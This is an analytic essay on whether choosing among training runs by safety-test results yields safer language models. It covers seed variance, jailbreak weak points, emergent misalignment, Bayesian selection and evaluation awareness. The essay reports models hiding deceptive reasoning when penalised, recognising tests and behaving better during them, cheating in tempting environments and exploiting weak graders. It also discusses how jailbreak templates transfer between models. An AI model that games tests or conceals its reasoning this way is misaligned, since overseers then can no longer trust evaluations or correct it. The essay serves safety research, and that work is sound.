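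These judgements don't depend on intent. A developer who trusts an inflated score makes the same mistake whether the cause was a plan, a habit or chance, and intent is hard to establish from the outside. Selection can produce behaviour that looks like deception in programs too simple to plan. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system timed each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

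Intent can still affect what happens after a developer repairs the test, because a model that was trying to pass could look for another way. But repeated selection can have a similar effect. When Ofria varied the test inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment.

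### Runs that differ only by seed

Gallego's results are weak evidence about what happens when a team picks the best of 20 runs from one recipe. His candidates came from a language model that saw the task description and the speed on every measured setting, and built on the best program so far. Runs from one recipe differ by random seed, which carries no information about the test, so selecting among them can favour only test-specific behaviour that arises by chance, and the selection happens only once. A developer who reads the failures and rewrites the recipe is closer to Gallego's loop, and an AI agent that does this automatically is closer still.

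Training runs with similar test scores can differ by chance in how well they handle new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested tissue-image classifiers on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Ten networks that differed in their pretraining seed had similar accuracy on familiar images but different accuracy on images from the new hospital. A high score on familiar images would therefore have been a poor guide to which network did best on the new hospital's images.

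They then retrained the last layer of each network with ten seeds, using one to ten passes through the data. The retraining seeds made little difference, but the number of passes mattered. In nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on images from the new hospital. Teney and colleagues found similar patterns, to different extents, in four of five other data sets.

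Many studies find the opposite, including Recht and colleagues' work on new images for old benchmarks. None of these experiments measured the safety of language models. But the tissue results suggest that choosing a checkpoint by its score may be riskier than choosing a seed that way, because training length can change how closely a model fits the familiar data.

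## How far identically trained models differ in safety

Choosing among runs can make a released model safer only if the runs differ in safety. Jordan's image classifiers hardly differed in accuracy, but training pushes every run towards high accuracy. Runs with similar accuracy may still differ in behaviour that the training data do not determine.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Researchers documented such differences before they studied safety training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer differed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

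The researchers then gave the models sentences designed to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, for example that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across models in five of the test's six main categories, so the seed had a large effect on only some kinds of sentence.

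D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Testing on such data can't distinguish the models, so chance can determine how they behave elsewhere. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and had practically equal accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of photographs that had been blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded. High accuracy on one kind of degradation did not reliably predict high accuracy on another.

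A more recent experiment measured a property closer to safety. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. For each of 100 images, a program then tried to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the network's answer. At one such size, it succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. (The program had five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful change exists.)

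The networks' results on two halves of the images had a correlation of about 0.97, so those differences were not due to chance in the choice of images. With photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, and Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not do as well on new data. But the spread between seeds on the Mars images was mostly 5 to 6 points, about what chance alone could produce with 100 images, so noise may explain much of the low correlation.

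### Separating the seed from luck in the answers

Comparing language models is harder because one model's answers to the same request vary. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. An AI judge classified every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict.

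Some of this variation came from the judge. At temperature zero, the verdicts on one model's answers changed for 81 requests, and the judge alone caused the change in at least nine of them. The models' own inconsistency was concentrated in borderline requests. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same verdict for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

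A test with one answer per prompt can make equally safe models look different. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 for two copies of a small Llama model, where the score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Both copies had been trained for four passes over Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions without safety examples. This problem affects these scores because the researchers sampled the answers at temperature 0.7, so the gap reflects both the training seed and luck in the answers.

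With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, chance variation in the answers gives each score a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. At that limit, the highest and lowest scores of five equally safe models would differ by 4.6 points on average. The nine-point gap was the largest among 20 combinations of model, data set and training length, and at the same limit, chance alone could make the largest of 20 such gaps about 8 points. Chance variation is probably smaller than that, because models answer many requests the same way every time, but the gap is still poor evidence of how much the seed matters. The evidence is stronger for the study's main finding that fine-tuning on harmless data made the models substantially more harmful with every seed.

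### Weak points follow the pretraining run

Chang and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by collecting 20 answers to every prompt. They started with 75 base models (models that have finished pretraining but have had no safety training), three for each of 25 recipes. They safety-trained each base model twice, using seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced the 150 models. In this training, the models first imitated example answers, including refusals, and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

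Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an AI judge called WildGuard marked the refusals. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of a model's answers that were not refusals. These shares form a profile of the model's weak points, and the researchers compared two models by correlating their profiles.

Because each share comes from only 20 answers, even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this with

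corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂)

where *r* is the measured correlation, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation to expect between two profiles of that same model, each from its own 20 answers. The researchers estimated it by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones. If *r* is 0.90 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is about 0.95.

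The table compares three kinds of model pair. A prompt "reliably works" on a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A template is fixed text that an attacker wraps around a harmful request, and the study used 91. The last column shows how often two templates ranked in the opposite order on the second model when one had been 10 to 20 points more successful than the other on the first.

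| The two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one and also on the other | Template order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Two pretraining runs on the same data therefore differ in their weak points almost as much as two runs on different data. The correlations had the same order in all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the researchers also found the gap between the first two rows in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and again after replacing the safety data. The gap remained when they labelled answers from four models by hand.

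The researchers also trained runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Neither kind of sharing raised the correlation detectably. Together with the same-seed reruns described earlier, this suggests that the similarity comes from sharing one particular trained base model.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. One reason is that some templates work on nearly every model, while nearly every model refuses the plainest requests. When the researchers removed the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, the gap between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Pretraining runs differ most in which combinations of template and request succeed. These combinations are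 distinctive enough that a model's results on 50 random prompts identified its pretraining run among all 75 about 98% of the time.

### How often a model fails

A model's overall failure rate is its average over all the jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in this rate to the recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 70%, 16% to 59% and 11% to 37%, respectively), so even the order of the three is uncertain. But the pretraining data clearly matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts make it fail.

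The post-training seed can change the failure rate while leaving the profile across prompts almost the same, because profiles are compared by correlation, which doesn't depend on the overall level. If one model complied three percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles would have a correlation of exactly 1.

A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If the base model and the post-training seed contribute to the variance in the ratio 32 to 19, their standard deviations are about 2.7 and 2.1 points. Each model gave about 64,000 answers, which limits the noise from random variation in those answers to around 0.2 points.

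The best of 20 post-training seeds from one base model would then be expected to fail about 4 points less often than the average seed. If the developer also repeated pretraining for each of the 20 models, the expected advantage would be about 6.4 points. Both figures assume that failure rates are normally distributed and that the developer can identify the best model on these prompts without error.

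Measured failure rates also depend on the judge. The WildGuard judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8%. A seed that changes how a model words its refusals could therefore change its measured failure rate without changing how safe it is.

These differences are large enough to mislead researchers who compare pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the comparison using all six models per recipe.

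### Behaviour that the training examples do not address

The 100 BERT models also started from one pretrained model, yet they differed enormously on swapped sentences, while the safety-trained pairs that shared a pretraining run were almost identical on jailbreaks. A likely reason is that the pairs' safety training included refusals of jailbreaks, whereas BERT's training examples did little to discourage the shortcut. If so, the post-training seed should matter more for behaviour that the training examples don't cover.

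Emergent misalignment is behaviour of this kind. It occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express harmful aims when answering unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and an AI judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

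The table lists the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed. Each number is how much lower the model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
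| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Three of the 12 models would have passed or failed this test depending on the seed. This doesn't prove that the seed changed their behaviour, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Two seeds are also too few to estimate the spread between runs.

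The seed may also affect when misalignment appears. With one seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40, but with the other, the last safe checkpoint was at step 12. A developer who tested only the first run and then stopped all later runs at step 20 could have released a misaligned model from the second.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the starting model and the data contribute to differences in safety. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. This fits the finding that the base model largely determines where a model fails, although they varied schedules,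 not seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so small changes to a training recipe may matter as much as a new seed.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight types of misaligned behaviour across 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. It found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in the kinds of misaligned behaviour they showed. The study compared models and data sets, so it doesn't show whether changing the seed has the same effect.

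### Choosing within one base model or across several

On this evidence, a developer who makes 20 post-training runs from one base model is choosing among models with nearly the same weak points. The best model may resist jailbreaks more often, but the jailbreaks that work best on it will mostly be the ones that work best on the others. An attacker who finds a good template for one model can probably use it on another. The similarity also helps the developer, because what testers learn from attacking one model remains useful for the rest.

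Earlier jailbreak tests are a weaker guide to models from a new pretraining run. Of the 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new run may need its own search for jailbreaks, even if the data and safety training are unchanged.

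Few developers can choose among many pretraining runs, because each is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 A100 GPU hours. Most selection will therefore be among post-training runs or checkpoints, whose weak points probably vary least.

This may not hold for the largest models. The safety-trained models in Chang and colleagues' study had at most a billion parameters, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could make two post-training seeds differ more than the correlation of 0.984 suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein tested much larger models, but with only two seeds and training data chosen to cause harm. None of these studies repeated the full training of a frontier model or measured whether the seed changes how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

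## Whether passing a safety test makes a run more likely to be safe

Runs from the same recipe can differ in how often they behave unsafely, so a developer who discards the runs that fail a safety test may end up with a safer model. The size of the improvement depends on how common safe runs are before selection and how well the test distinguishes them from unsafe ones. Matt MacDermott argued for this kind of selection in his March 2025 Alignment Forum post, which compares validating on an alignment test with training on it.

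### Counting the models that pass

MacDermott writes about aligned models, and "safe" can stand for that here. He assumes the following:

1. The developer has a list of training ideas, most of them bad. Only 10% of the models they produce are safe.
2. The test is good but imperfect. 90% of safe models pass it, and so do 10% of unsafe ones.
3. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it once, at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea at random.
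4. The test plays no part in the training.

Out of 100 such runs, the developer should expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 safe models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 unsafe models | 9 | 81 |

Eighteen models pass and nine of them are safe. A developer who stops at the first pass therefore gets a safe model half the time, compared with one time in ten for a developer who doesn't test. Getting a pass takes between five and six runs on average.

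The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a claim:

odds of safety after a pass = likelihood ratio × odds of safety before the test

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often safe models pass than unsafe ones. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The odds that a model is safe are 1 to 9 before the test, so they are even after a pass. For other starting points and other tests, the table gives the chance that a passing model is safe.

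| Safe runs before testing | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

MacDermott argues that a developer who detects misalignment has options besides halting AI development or training against the detector. He concedes that selection achieves little when safe runs are rare and the test only weakly separates safe models from unsafe ones. If only 1% of runs are safe and safe models pass just twice as often as unsafe ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being safe.

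The calculation does not depend on how many models the developer discards before one passes. A developer who keeps training unsafe models will eventually get one that passes by luck. But under these assumptions each new run has the same chance of producing a safe model, so the proportion of safe models among those that pass stays the same.

Supporters of selection say it raises the share of safe models, while critics say it picks out the unsafe models that the test can't catch. Both descriptions fit the 18 models that pass. The test removed 81 of the 90 unsafe models, and the nine that remain are the ones it missed.

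Whether a second test would help depends on why the nine unsafe models passed. If they were lucky with the prompts, a fresh set would catch about eight of them, and the share of safe models among those that pass twice would rise to 90%. If they have a fault that this kind of test cannot detect, they will all pass again and the developer will learn nothing. MacDermott notes that a few decent detectors could together match one very good detector if they are independent. Two independent detectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would have a combined ratio of 81. Two sets of prompts in the same style are unlikely to come close to that.

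### Training on the same test

For comparison, MacDermott considers a developer who adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. He assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for every unsafe model that fails, another unsafe model with almost the same weights passes. Gradient training can then make a failing model pass by changing it slightly, while leaving it unsafe. If this happens in every run, all 100 models pass, and a model that passes still has the original 10% chance of being safe.

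He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first person who succeeds does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase, so people who speak no French look it up before they arrive.

MacDermott derives the 50% figure mathematically from his premises, but the 10% figure is, as he says, a guess about where gradient training leads. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI experiment that supports the guess for detectors that read a model's written reasoning. Researchers penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning while keeping the behaviour they had wanted to remove. The experiment is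 weaker evidence about tests of what a model does, where the easiest way to pass may sometimes be to behave better.

### How much selection can change

Selection has a limit that gradient training lacks. Suppose a developer trains *K* independent runs, and each has some trait with probability *p*. The chosen run can have the trait only if at least one of the *K* runs has it, and the chance of that is at most *K* times *p*. So, for any trait and any way of choosing,

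chance that the chosen run has the trait ≤ *K* × *p*

For independent runs the exact ceiling is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is slightly lower.

If one run in 10,000 produces a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, the highest-scoring of 20 runs would have that trait at most 1 time in 500, even if the trait guaranteed the top score. Rarity also limits selection for good traits. If only 1% of runs are safe, a developer using a perfect test on 20 runs would have only an 18% chance of finding a safe one.

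A developer who stops at the first pass has no fixed *K*, but the average number of runs can take its place because it equals one divided by the pass rate. In MacDermott's example, this average is about 5.6, so a trait found in 10% of runs can appear in at most 56% of the models that pass. Of the models that pass, 50% are safe, which is close to this limit because nearly all safe models pass.

Gradient training has no comparable limit. It almost always produces a model that answers in fluent English, even though random initial weights practically never do. Adding a safety penalty to the loss can likewise create a way of passing the safety test that no run would have had without the penalty.

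The limit gives little protection against traits that are already common. If one run in ten has learned to refuse anything that looks like a benchmark prompt, selecting the best of 20 runs will pick such a model nearly every time. Repeated rounds also weaken the limit, because each round can start from models that the previous one favoured. Kovařík and colleagues mention weeds that evolved to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the plants they recognised as weeds. That took many generations of plants descended from the ones that had escaped, whereas a single choice among independent runs involves no inheritance.

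### When earlier failures count against a pass

The calculation so far assumed that the developer knows how common safe runs are. In practice nobody knows this rate, and all the attempts share it, so a failure is evidence about every other attempt, including the one that eventually passes.

Suppose a developer thinks safety is equally likely to be easy, meaning half of all runs are safe, or hard, meaning 1% are. On MacDermott's test, half of all runs fail if safety is easy, and 89% fail if it is hard. Each failure is therefore evidence that safety is hard.

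| Failures before the first pass | Chance that safety is easy | Chance that the passing model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 75% |
| 1 | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |

A developer whose model passes on the first attempt has much better grounds for confidence that it is safe than one whose model passes after ten failures. Someone who ignored the failures and used the average base rate would give both models a 75% chance of being safe.

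A commenter on MacDermott's post raised this objection, expecting that either many alignment ideas will work or almost none will. Another commenter answered that testing still helps wherever some ideas work and others don't. The longer reply to the post, on the same site, gives reasons to expect a shared base rate. The ideas come from one community whose members talk to each other, and sometimes from the same person. To an outsider, the resulting runs may look nearly identical apart from a few settings.

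Runs that differ only by seed share even more. In the extreme case, a recipe makes either every run safe or every run unsafe. If a developer thinks the recipe has a 10% chance of being safe, one pass raises that to 50%, as before. But one failure followed by one pass leaves it at 10%, because the two results cancel. Two failures and a pass lower it to about 1%. Under this assumption, if the first run fails, retraining with new seeds until one passes gives the developer no more reason to think the recipe is safe than they had at the start, however good the final score is.

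Real recipes fall somewhere between these extremes. Chang and colleagues found that two safety-trained copies of one base model had nearly the same weak points but somewhat different overall failure rates. New post-training seeds therefore give the developer a real choice when the safety property is the overall failure rate, but they are close to the all-or-nothing case when it is a shared weak point.

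### Revising the recipe after a failure

Changing the recipe after a failure, as the reply to MacDermott's post recommends, can raise the share of safe runs. The reply writes Bayes' rule separately for each way of training:

odds of safety after a pass = likelihood ratio under this training × odds of safety under this training

Using a test to guide training can lower the likelihood ratio of a pass but raise the starting odds that a run is safe. Whether a run that passes is then more likely to be safe depends on which changes more. The figures below are invented to illustrate this tradeoff.

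| How the developer uses failures | Safe runs before testing | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Passing models that are safe | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards the model and draws again | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Revises the recipe and mostly fixes the cause | 40% | 95% | 50% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Revises the recipe and mostly fixes the symptoms | 15% | 95% | 50% | 25% | 1.8 |

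Both kinds of revision make the test a much poorer guide, but of the two, only fixing the symptoms leaves the developer worse off. The developer can't tell from the test results which has happened, because the pass rate rises either way. The reply also considers a test that safe and unsafe models pass equally often, which does no harm if the training made most runs safe. Selection does harm when unsafe models pass more often than safe ones, and the developer would then do better to keep the first model without testing it.

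Cost is another reason to favour revision. According to the reply, organisations will probably abandon a strict approach after discarding a few very expensive runs. A developer who can afford only one attempt may have to release a model that fails the test, so the chance that this one model is safe matters more than the test's value as a filter.

The reply also argues more broadly that validation and training can't be cleanly separated. Almost anything a developer could measure has some relation to alignment, so an ordinary training objective already rewards some signs of it. Training text from the internet may contain examples of the test, and safety training includes refusals much like those the test looks for. MacDermott's fourth premise, that the test plays no part in training, is therefore a matter of degree. The reply is right about this, but training on the prompts a model failed departs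 much further from the premise than using only the pass-or-fail verdict.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tracking signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and using them to decide, among other things, whether to continue or modify the training. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI says that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that revising a model can fix the causes of unsafe behaviour when the test comes from real failures. However, OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training in the same period, and its account does not separate the effects.

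### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness can undermine the argument for selection. If unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it, they pass about as often as safe ones. The likelihood ratio then approaches one, and the share of safe models is about the same after selection as before.

Even a minority of unsafe models that recognise the test can make passing it weaker evidence of safety. Suppose one in ten of the 90 unsafe models in MacDermott's example always recognises the test and always behaves well in it. These nine models pass, as do about eight of the other 81, so only 34% of the passing models are safe. The models that recognise the test make up 9% of all runs but about 34% of the runs that pass. This is the largest increase the limit on selection allows, because every model that recognises the test passes. If half of the unsafe models were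 like this, only 15% of the passing models would be safe.

Kovařík and colleagues work through a more detailed case. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never writes vulnerable code, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case the assistant would prefer to write vulnerable code in real use. The table applies Bayes' rule to their figures for the misaligned assistant.

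| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing assistant is aligned | Vulnerable outputs if it is misaligned and passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | about 23,000 | over 99.99% | about 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from use and sets its rate to suit its aims | 37% | 2.7 | 73% | about 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 1 | 50% | up to 10,000 |

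The evidence from 1,000 clean results ranges from almost conclusive to worthless, depending on what the assistant can recognise and how it responds. In the middle case, an assistant that can't tell tests from real use has to behave well nearly everywhere to be released at all, so even a misaligned one does limited harm. This assumes that behaving well in real use is worth no more to the assistant than not being released. Realistic tests can therefore reduce harm even when they provide only modest evidence of safety.

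Running more tests doesn't always help. In another version of the model, the assistant sometimes meets situations that could only occur in real use, so it can pass any number of tests and still misbehave in those situations. These are simple models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their results as facts about real systems. They also say that an AI doesn't need desires or consciousness to behave this way. Volkswagen's diesel cars had no intentions, but their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

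### How well models recognise tests

Awareness of being tested can ruin a test only if unsafe models recognise the test, change their behaviour because of it, and do so in a way that helps them pass. Researchers have measured recognition the most thoroughly of the three.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench*, a project involving LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They showed these to 12 models and asked each up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

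The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model's ratings follow normal distributions of equal width, a model that scores 0.76 sorts about 69% of transcripts correctly, and one that scores 0.89 sorts about 81% correctly. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

The score depends partly on which model wrote the transcripts, because those written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that read them. Li and colleagues also used a fifth of the transcripts to choose each model's questions, testing every combination of up to five from a list of 20. With over 21,000 combinations, some winner's curse is likely. They confirmed on separate transcripts that the chosen questions worked, but the reported scores cover all the transcripts, including those used to choose the questions, so they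 may be slightly too high.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how often models recognise a test unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test in their written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that write no reasoning before they answer mention a test less than 1% of the time.

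Newer models from several developers show more signs of recognizing tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's tests, showed voiced awareness rising from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from near-zero awareness to almost the level of American ones within a few months. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi thinks the similar scores mean that OpenAI is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading over time. That follows if the extra awareness improves scores, but the card's statement does not establish that it does.

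Models can learn to reason about being evaluated even when developers don't train them on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study what they call metagaming, which includes this reasoning. Li and colleagues cite this work as showing that metagaming emerged in OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. Keeping a safety test out of training, as MacDermott recommends, therefore may not preserve the test's likelihood ratio.

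### What recognition does to behaviour

The clearest comparison of tests with real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen tested six OpenAI models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning it should respect, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

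Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring the warning look like the right answer. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

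The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result is hard to explain as an attempt to look safe, because the models looked less safe in the test. A model that misreads the purpose of an exercise may be trying to do the right thing.

Misreading can also weaken a test as a filter. If it cut the pass rate of safe models from 90% to 50% and left unsafe models at 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 5, and MacDermott's developer would end up with a safe model 36% of the time. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the test nevertheless tended to do better in production, which is encouraging because selection depends on how models rank. But these were six different models, and runs from one recipe may differ much less.

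*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, which it describes as very tentative, that found a change in the direction the objection predicts. The experiment put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

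A change of that size could decide whether a model passes. If a developer required 20 clean attempts in a row, and the attempts were independent, a model that cheats 34% of the time would pass about one test in 4,000, while a model that cheats 7% of the time would pass almost one in four.

The added line informed the model both that this was a benchmark and that behaviour was what counted. Hsu and Arnesen found that only the second kind of information had much effect on OpenAI's models. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better to make a good impression, or it may have taken the line as an instruction not to cheat. Results from one environment are not enough to tell which explanation is right. On peralice's wider set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it did exploit a flawed task from another benchmark, and peralice concluded that the two models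 exploit weak graders to a similar extent. A developer who chose between them using the tempting environments alone might have overestimated the difference.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can weaken the patterns associated with recognising a test and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Results on other evaluations changed little. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it would be in real use.

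The card also offers a more innocent explanation, which is that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real requests, and suppressing the habit would make it worse at spotting misuse. thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in a later model. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it, which suggests that awareness did not account for all of its advantage over those models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness much more than earlier models did, but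 with only modest effects on behaviour.

The effects of test awareness may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For this card, an automated investigator reviewed transcripts of safety audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

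cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that, the 43% cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio. It could include a model that hides bad behaviour, one that helps with a suspicious request because it assumes nobody will be harmed, and one that mentions its suspicion and then does what it would have done anyway.

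A system card that reports only evaluation awareness cannot show whether passing a test is evidence of safety, because that depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often safe and unsafe models pass. To estimate this ratio, researchers would need to test models they already know to be unsafe from other evidence and count how many pass. The studies described here tested models whose true safety nobody knew.

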